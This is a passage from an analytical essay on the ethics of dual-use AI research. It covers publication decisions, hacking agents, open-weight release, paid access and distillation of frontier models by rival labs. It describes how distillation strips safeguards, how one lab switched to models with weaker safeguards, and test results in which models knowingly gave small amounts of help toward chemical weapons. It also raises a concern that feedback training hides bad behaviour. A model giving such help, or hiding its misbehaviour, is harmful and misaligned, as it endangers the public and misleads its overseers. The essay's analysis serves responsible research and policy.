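Research is dual-use if people can use its results for both good and harm. Almost all research fits this definition, so funders and ethicists usually reserve special precautions for "dual-use research of concern", a life-sciences term for work that someone could directly misuse to do serious harm.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2003 that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable consequences of what they do, and that the value of knowledge doesn't release them from it. They needn't foresee everything. Hahn could hardly have expected a bomb when he began bombarding uranium, but Joliot had received a letter about the danger. A sensible standard for what researchers should foresee is what a competent colleague would expect after thinking it through and asking someone who knows about the likely victims. If Firm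 A's researchers know nothing about hospital computers, for example, they could ask a hospital.

Scientists can't just make discoveries and rely on regulators to control their use and on users to behave well. As with the mother and the violent boyfriend, the danger comes from people already known not to behave well. Regulators can help, but they are often slow or clumsy. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled items. Happe and colleagues recount that the rules got in the way of ordinary security work, such as sharing newly found flaws across borders. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to implement the original wording, and the countries narrowed it.

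Scientists aren't ideal judges of their own papers, since publishing brings them credit and they may know little about attackers. In 2011 two teams made a dangerous bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that they leave out key details, then supported publication after the teams revised their papers. Review is much more useful before an experiment starts. By the time the board supported publication, the work was finished and many people had heard about it.

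Douglas thought scientists could hand their responsibility to someone else only by accepting close supervision, which most wouldn't want. That seems right. Firm A can share the decision with a reviewer who understands the danger and can stop publication, but it can't hand the decision to a regulator who will never see the paper.

### Attackers and defenders

A reviewer needs a way to decide which papers to hold back. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed comparing how much a publication helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent that misuse.

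In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator, GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University copied the model to show that the delay was futile. Other researchers argued that defenders needed access to such models to study them, as they do with flaws in software. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

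Publication helps attackers most when they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Since anyone who can discover a method can also use it, the chance that a paper makes the difference is the chance that a reader can use the method minus the chance that the reader would have found it alone. With invented figures, this might be 5% − 0% = 5% for an amateur, 100% − 95% = 5% for a leading laboratory, and 90% − 20% = 70% for a firm with good engineers and few original ideas.

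Different parts of a publication help different people. A new insight is most useful to skilled rivals, who can write the code themselves, while finished code helps people with less skill. Trained weights help those who can't afford the computing power, though releasing them raises other problems. Firm A can therefore publish some parts and withhold others.

On the defenders' side, it matters whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparisons between fields come out roughly like this:

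| What someone publishes | Can defenders fix the problem? | How easily does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a computer program | Usually, often within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only by giving up master keys | Slowly, one lock at a time |
| How to enrich uranium | No, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bunker | There is little to spread |
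| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly, if software can detect the imitation | Slowly, because people rely on voices to recognise one another |

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI belongs mostly in the last row because it automates things that people do, and so lets attackers exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade detectors, and checking every call would require a great deal of surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

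Their contrast between the two fields has held up less well than their framework. In 2020 the AI systems that raised concern mostly imitated people. By April 2026, as Happe and colleagues note, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. A paper on training better models can now affect software security directly, by helping attackers find flaws and helping defenders fix them first.

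Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend ignoring the argument that another group will publish soon anyway. They say researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This stops every laboratory from using the others as a reason to publish, but it is hard to follow when another laboratory has already refused to hold back. Once Joliot's March paper was out, Szilard's colleagues gained little by withholding the same result.

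The framework is mainly about deliberate attackers, but an appendix extends it to careless users like Firm B. With careless users, the danger comes partly from the technology itself, so researchers can sometimes fix the technology before they publish. Firm A could delay publishing its method until it can include an easy safety test. A company in a hurry might still skip the test, but it would no longer have the excuse that testing was difficult.

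### Agents that break into computers

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. AI agents can now do much of this work, and their developers have to decide whether to publish them. Security researchers have debated a similar choice for decades. Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws and tools openly, which forces companies to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure warn the affected company privately and publish once it has had time to fix the flaw.

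Happe and colleagues think that neither tradition fits these agents well. Older tools did a limited set of things in limited settings, and running them took skill. An agent chooses its own actions, and its effects are hard to limit. It also takes much less skill to operate, so many more people can use it.

Skilled testers are scarce, and publishing these agents could let organisations that can't hire them test their own systems. Happe and colleagues accept that this may help defenders in the long run, but they expect attackers to gain more in the short term. They argue that developers should withhold a tool that helps malicious use much more than defence, even though this goes against the hacker community's belief in openness. They also want review boards to assess the riskiest projects before publication, and they think an agent that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should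 stay in isolated test environments.

Safeguards built into a published agent don't solve the problem, because users can read the code and remove them. Requiring a person to approve each step prevents accidents but not deliberate attacks, because a criminal using the agent will approve the steps.

Known cases of AI misuse give some support to both sides. Reports from the companies that run the models suggest that attackers have mostly used the models to speed up familiar work, and rarely for new kinds of attack. But in July 2026 researchers documented the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, and someone used an openly available agent to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

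The paper reports that Cochise, a research prototype of such an agent, became 16 to 25 times as successful when it ran on a newer generation of models, released around November 2025. This makes foreseeability harder to judge, because an agent published when models are weak may become far more dangerous without any change to its code. The authors didn't make the newer models, but they could see that models were improving every few months. They should judge an agent by the models that people are likely to run it on over the next few years. By that standard, publishing the test results and the defences that worked is much easier to justify than publishing the agent.

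### Safety research that made models more capable

Firm A's method was meant to improve performance. Some influential techniques came from people who were trying to make AI safer.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences. A person looks at two short clips of a system's behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. A second model then learns to give each clip a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring A is

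P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 88% of the time. The system then practises behaviour that earns high scores. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to define mathematically. This mattered for safety because people often can't specify exactly what they want from an AI system but can recognise it.

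OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

Christiano defended research on human feedback in a January 2023 essay. He thought it was the simplest approach to alignment with a real chance of working, and that researchers had to try it before they could study harder problems. He also thought it had added little to AI progress, because companies could have got most of the benefit by training models on good examples, and because the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum that hosted the discussion, thought he underestimated how much the method had helped turn language models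 into products. Others worried that it teaches models to produce whatever people approve of, which can hide bad behaviour without removing it.

What has happened since that exchange doesn't fully vindicate either side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, examined new figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But the training behind reasoning models relies heavily on answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and not on people comparing outputs, so the 2017 paper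 deserves only part of the credit or blame for that progress.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provides a smaller example. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, a model can use them to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Late that year H3's designers, who were developing an alternative to the standard architecture for language models, used a test based on induction heads to identify a weakness in their type of model, and built a layer to fix it. Mamba's designers used a similar test for their successor to H3, published in 2023. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with standard ones.

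A citation doesn't prove that the later work depended on the earlier one. The H3 team also used an older kind of memory test, which might have exposed much the same weakness. Still, it was foreseeable that a better understanding of how models work would help people build better models.

A safety purpose gives researchers a better reason to publish, but it doesn't limit what readers do with the paper. Publishing is easier to justify when the safety benefit depends on other people using the technique. Training with human feedback could make rival companies' models better behaved only if those companies learned about it, so that benefit required publication. If a safety team finds a trick that mainly makes training cheaper, it can use the trick privately without losing any safety benefit.

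### Disclosure decisions in late 2026

Companies now also face these decisions about discoveries their models help produce. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

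Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports withholding the methods. Defenders can already switch to newer encryption standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and don't share the weaknesses. They need to know that they should hurry, but only attackers need to know how an attack would work. Switching is also slow. The two companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

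Secrecy can only delay attackers here. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. The announcement is also an idea hazard, since it confirms to every capable attacker that AI can find such weaknesses. Because outsiders couldn't check the findings, they had trouble judging how worried to be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

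Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had chosen to publish its record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, which it could have kept private. The record, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), uses log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He hoped companies could use log-perplexity to agree on how fast to proceed.

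Outsiders quickly used the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used data on 13 models. They found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. That is valuable evidence for judging how quickly AI is advancing.

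The figures OpenAI published are also useful to rivals. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. A company that doubted this now has a reason to spend more on pretraining. In terms of the ten ideas, OpenAI didn't name the one that works, but it showed that the search was worth continuing. OpenAI may have been right to publish anyway, because companies can't agree on common limits without some common measure. But if they never agree, publication will have given rivals useful information while giving the public only a better view of the race.

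Anthropic made the opposite choice in the same month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and interviews with staff, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, including that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

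A critic of Firm A would ask for this restraint, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress down, but accepted them if the alternative was no report. Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information but suspects that the redacted material includes the same kind of figures that OpenAI published. If so, two companies that both say they worry about racing made opposite decisions about whether to publish the same kind of data.

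Secrecy can also hide facts that would hardly help a rival. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just under 2. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing the 1.97 figure would have let the public see how close the company was to a factor of 2, and nobody could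 have used it to build a better model.

Shevlane and Dafoe raised this problem in 2020, noting that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold them accountable. Laboratories can reduce the problem by showing sensitive evidence to people who aren't competitors. The British MP Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic declined, again because disclosure could accelerate other developers. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne accepted that this might justify keeping the material from the public, but said it didn't justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

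Byrne has the stronger argument. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so the worry about helping rivals applies only if the report leaks. Anthropic could limit that risk by letting members read the report under supervision without taking copies. It had already trusted METR's staff with the same evidence.

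## Is a developer answerable when its model is copied or misused?

A company that publishes none of its methods can still spread its models' abilities, because it has to let people use the models to earn money from them. Suppose Firm A keeps its training method secret and uses it to build a powerful model. It could put the weights online for anyone to download, or keep them and charge customers for access. An attacker could misuse the model either way. If Firm A charges for access, Firm B could also open accounts under false names, save the model's answers and train its own model on them, without seeing Firm A's method or weights.

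| | What the developer supplies | What it can know about the user | What it can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, which anyone can copy and alter | Almost nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded |
| Paid access that a customer misuses | Answers and actions, one request at a time | The requests, the payments and the pattern of use | Every future request |
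| Fraudulent access for distillation | Answers that a rival turns into training data | The pattern of use, though perhaps not who is behind it | Future answers, but not saved ones or the model a rival trains on them |

### Releasing the weights

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, its developer has to judge the danger before release. Suppose a company learns three months after launch that its model is unexpectedly good at attacking hospital computers, and that attackers would find the model useful for two years after launch. If the company sells access, it can start blocking such requests and limit the danger to about three months, but if it released the weights, the hospitals are in danger for the full two years. The danger can also grow after release. The hacking agent Cochise became far more successful when it ran on newer models, and an old model can similarly become more dangerous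 when someone builds a better agent around it.

Defenders of open release usually reply that marginal risk is what matters: the risk a release adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, ordinary software and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst picks a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, then asks how much risk the open model adds and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

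For example, suppose 1,000 amateurs attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and 20 succeed with the tools they already have. A company then releases an open model, all 1,000 use it, and 23 succeed. The model played a part in 23 successful attacks, but its marginal risk is three additional successful attacks a year. Measuring marginal risk is a fair way to decide whether a release makes the world more dangerous, and it avoids blaming a model for everything its users do.

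But the argument is weaker when many companies use it. If ten companies each release a slightly better model, and each release adds three successful attacks, the total rises from 20 to 50. Every company can truthfully say it added only three to what was already possible, because each counts the earlier releases as part of the background. The ten polluters who killed Sally could each make a similar excuse. A company that relies on marginal risk should therefore also compare its release with a world in which nobody had released such models, especially if it expects others to follow its example.

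Kapoor and colleagues also described benefits of open weights, which let more people adapt models to their needs, let outside researchers examine them, and keep a few companies from making all the decisions about how people use AI. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers to look for weaknesses in its systems without sending patient data to anyone. It could also rely on keeping the model, since the developer can't withdraw it or raise its price. So permanence makes a release more useful as well as dangerous. But the benefits are also marginal, because a hospital that already has a good open model gains only what the new one adds.

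How much a release adds also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates the lag since then. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, gives scores on Epoch's index of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

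The best American score rose by 21 points in 17 months, from about 142 in January 2025 to about 163 when Fable 5 appeared in June 2026. At a steady rate, it would have passed 158 around February 2026, about five months before Kimi K3. But SCSP's estimate of the gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 in November 2025. American companies have also released stronger models since Fable 5.

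If open models reach a dangerous ability about five months after closed ones, a closed developer's safeguards give defenders about five months to prepare. That time can be valuable, as it was for the hospitals that were installing protection a few at a time. A company that releases an open model as capable as the best closed ones removes that time altogether, while releasing one that is a year behind may add very little danger.

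CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

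Both sides can use this finding. Someone who looks only for new kinds of attack will find almost no marginal risk. But if an attack that took a working day now takes an hour, the same person can try eight a day, and some of the targets will have poor security. The finding doesn't show how much open weights contributed, because attackers also used resold access, and those who lost one might have switched to the other.

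### Selling access

Selling access to a model brings a company closer to doing harm than releasing the weights would, because the model carries out each request while the company still controls it. The company is more like a locksmith who opens a door for a burglar than a shop that sells the burglar lockpicks. The locksmith takes part in the burglary even if he has no idea whose house it is, while the shop has no further part in it after the sale. Keeping control of the model also gives the company a chance to notice what is happening and stop.

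Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda, and attempts at weapons development and biological misuse. In one case, the people behind a network of fake dating apps used Anthropic's model, Claude, to defraud the apps' users. Others used Claude for systems that identified and monitored dissidents. These cases show that Anthropic can stop a customer who misuses its model, though often only after the misuse has begun. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of how common misuse is.

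A seller may also know about weaknesses in its own model. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were more susceptible to misuse in new tests. In some settings where they operated a computer, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. A company that finds such a weakness before launch can fix it, delay the launch or watch for people exploiting it. If it does none of these and a customer exploits the weakness, it can't claim it didn't know.

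The company can't simply block everyone who looks suspicious. Suppose it has a million customers and 100 of them are planning something seriously harmful. Its detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of honest customers. It will flag 95 dangerous customers and 9,999 honest ones, so more than 99% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that AI companies had had mixed success in preventing misuse and that stricter controls would probably catch legitimate users too.

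This doesn't excuse a company for doing nothing. It can ask flagged customers for more information before closing their accounts, and reserve the strictest checks for requests that could lead to the worst harm. But a company can take reasonable care and still let some attackers through, so a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the company was careless.

Some controls on misuse create problems for honest customers. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of a restriction that makes Claude Fable 5 less helpful to people building rival models. Anthropic said that enforcing its ban on this use would avoid accelerating those most willing to break its terms, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Unlike its safeguards for biology or hacking, this one was invisible to users, who would just get worse help. A company may have good reason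 not to tell a suspected rival about the restriction, but honest customers restricted by mistake can't complain if they don't know it happened.

### How a copy can lose its safeguards

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Someone sends the teacher many questions or tasks and saves its answers. The student then trains on those answers much as it would on any other text. Training lowers the student's log-perplexity on the teacher's answers, which means it predicts them better. If training raises the probability the student gives a piece of text from 5% to 50%, its log-perplexity on that text falls from about 3.0 to about 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student becomes more likely to respond as the teacher would.

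Google researchers developed distillation for large models in 2015. In their version, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave each answer, such as 70% for one, 20% for another and 10% for a third. Customers normally see only the teacher's text, which contains less information, so copying from it takes more examples, but it still works.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. A student trained only on the right answer to a hard mathematics problem learns little about how to solve the next one, but written steps give it a method to imitate. This is why companies usually hide the full reasoning. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to produce work that gets high marks.

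The safeguards can disappear because the student learns from the teacher's answers, and many safeguards lie outside the model. These include programs that screen requests, staff who investigate accounts and rules about who can become a customer. The student could learn the teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the training data contained enough refusals. Someone copying a model's programming skills sends it programming tasks, few of which call for a refusal. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that a copied model can keep strong programming skills while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training.

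Avoiding dangerous subjects doesn't fully solve the problem, because reasoning skills are useful for many purposes. For example, someone who learns to find faults in ordinary software has learned much of what it takes to attack a hospital's software. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation from a frontier model helped produce dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects.

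When Firm B trains a model to copy Firm A's, it gets the abilities without the safety work, but it can still add safeguards of its own. If it sells the copy without testing it, the missing safeguards are mainly Firm B's fault.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from Claude without permission. They had sent Claude over 16 million requests and received its answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

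By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave figures for five:

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
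| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The totals cover different periods, so they can mislead. DeepSeek had a smaller total than Moonshot but averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's 250,000. In June, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of at least 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure overlaps with that one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

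Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One person, probably connected with the Chinese military, asked what seemed to be Moonshot's model to analyse camera footage of a single individual. Claude actually did the work, for a user Anthropic would not have sold access to. So fraud can give forbidden users access to the model itself, as well as help a rival build a copy.

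Two days before that September report, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In this advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also advised American companies to watch for suspicious use, share information about it, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

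China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and its spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry had already responded in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

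The accused companies have said less in response. Alibaba didn't respond to the same newspaper's request for comment on Anthropic's June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder others were climbing.

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics distil other people's models for research. But that reply is relevant only if Chinese companies did copy American models, and even then it wouldn't excuse the fraud of using false identities to copy from a company that had refused permission.

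### How much the copying helped

How much copying contributed to a rival's progress affects the responsibility of the developer that was copied, as well as the copier's. Anthropic wrote in February that the accused laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, American developers contributed a good deal to models that they consider unsafe. If copying made little difference, their contribution was small. A developer can't attribute a rival's progress mostly to copying and also call its own contribution trivial.

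Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models in the United States, made an independent estimate from the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's were more substantial. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange, those two companies' exchanges would total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of similar data in one stage of its training, and Lambert thought it would be reasonable to use ten times as many.

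Lambert still doubted that copying was crucial. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and it takes research to learn which ones help. The best models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using scores for its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace that. He suspected that Chinese laboratories copied partly because they lacked chips, since buying answers is a way of using someone else's computers.

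Toner similarly concluded in April that distillation clearly helped Chinese companies, though public evidence didn't show by how much, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so closely. Distillation lets a company speed up or skip some stages of development, but it can't reproduce a whole model. Toner also pointed to Chinese researchers' own innovations, hacking, and employees who carry secrets from one company to another.

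Both estimates came before the September figures. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as Olmo 3 used in that stage. Alibaba may not have trained on all of them, and it also used Claude for other research work. But the amount of data is now too large to call negligible, and the open question is how much a company can learn from it.

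The American agencies' stronger claim, that copying was the core of these companies' strategy, rests partly on how large and sophisticated the campaigns were. That shows the companies wanted the data badly, but it doesn't show how much they gained from it. The advisory's dates also conflict, because it said DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the models it listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions, but they didn't say so.

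Benchmark scores can't settle the matter either because, as SCSP notes, a shrinking gap doesn't show whether Chinese companies caught up through their own engineering or through copying. The most useful figure for judging responsibility would be how many months copying saved them, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Knowledge also flows the other way. One reader told Lambert that Anthropic could improve its products by studying the models and papers that Chinese developers publish.

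### Can a victim of theft be an enabler?

Holding a company responsible for what someone took from it by fraud may be less unfair than it seems, because people sometimes do blame the victim of a theft. Nobody blames the owner of a kitchen knife if a burglar steals it and stabs a stranger. But people do blame someone who leaves a loaded gun in an unlocked car on a street where thieves break into cars every week, because the gun is more dangerous than the knife, locking it away is easy and the owner knew about the thefts.

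In the Bulldozer case, the vandal wronged the worker who left his keys behind, but the worker still owed something to the owners of the wrecked property. A developer defrauded by a rival can be in the same position. It has a complaint against the rival, but it can't use the fraud to answer a hospital that asks why the model was so easy to copy.

A fraud can meet all three of Bazargan-Forward's conditions for harming someone through another agent. The hardest condition to establish is that the rival needed the copied answers, because estimates of their value vary widely and the rival could perhaps have copied from another company.

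Anthropic said that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards protected one model but also led Zhipu to target others, so one developer's care has limited value if its other models, or its competitors', remain easier to copy.

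Copying is easier to foresee once earlier cases are public. A company launching a model in 2023 might not have expected rivals to copy it on a huge scale. But OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025, Anthropic's February account showed that a rival could switch to copying a new model within a day, and by September the American government had issued a formal warning. A company that now puts a frontier model on sale should expect people to try to copy it, just as a gun shop owner who has been burgled should expect the burglars to return for new stock.

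A developer can expect a rival to try to copy its model without expecting a disaster. For a disaster to follow, the rival also has to succeed and release the copy without adequate safeguards, and someone who wants to do serious harm has to get it. But Anthropic has publicly warned that copied models are unlikely to keep their safeguards and that the danger multiplies if a rival then releases the weights, so it has foreseen the later steps as well.

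The standard covers what a company was in a position to know, so it doesn't punish companies for investigating their customers. Anthropic would have known much less if it had never investigated its own. But once copying is a well-known danger, a company that doesn't check for it is at least as answerable as one that does, and it has done less to protect people.

A company's obligations also depend on what it can do. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Withholding a model altogether is the surest protection, but it also prevents honest customers from using the model. Lambert doubted that any leading laboratory would stop selling access to its models, because that access is such an important product.

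Better defences are a less drastic option. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers obtained by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure, a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens.

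A 99% reduction leaves a tenth of what a 90% reduction does. Alibaba averaged about 50 million exchanges a month between May and July. If the reduction applied evenly to all of them, about 5 million a month would remain after a 90% cut and 500,000 after a 99% cut. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 5 million exchanges a month would exceed Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens within a month, while 500,000 a month would take between seven weeks and four months to reach that total. Anthropic's own research also found that copying could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

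A company can count only the copying it detects, so a fall in the count could partly mean that copiers have become harder to spot. No defence can recover what they have already saved. Still, if a company could achieve the large reduction in the October 2026 figures, people can reasonably ask whether it could have done so sooner. The answer depends on when it knew enough to develop the new methods. A company with much weaker defences than its competitors will find it harder to say that it did all it reasonably could.

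### How the theories judge the three cases

The theories disagree about these cases less because of what the attacker does than because of what they think a developer must have contributed:

| Account | Open weights | Paid access that a customer misuses | Fraud and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary intervention principle | The attacker's free choice normally relieves the developer | The same | The same, and the rival's reckless choice may relieve it too |
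| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm | Enabling harm, but close to doing it, because the developer's system carries out the requests | Enabling harm, if the copied answers helped |
| Comparing outcomes | Only the extra attacks, such as 3 of the 23 | Attacks the customer couldn't have made with another model | Harm that came from the rival's model arriving sooner |
| Barry on groups of contributors | A contributor to all 23 attacks | A contributor to every attack that used the model | A contributor if the copied answers were part of what produced the harmful ability |
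| Lepora and Goodin | More blame because release is hard to reverse, less if similar models are available | More blame if the developer ignores warning signs, since it could stop | Less blame because several choices intervene, more as copying becomes predictable |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/5, if the attacker would otherwise have used any of four other models | 1/5, on the same assumption | 1/2, if the rival copied two developers and either alone would have been enough |
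| Kutz | No complicity without a shared project | The same, unless the developer joins the customer's project | No complicity |
| Floridi | Full responsibility by default | The same | The same |

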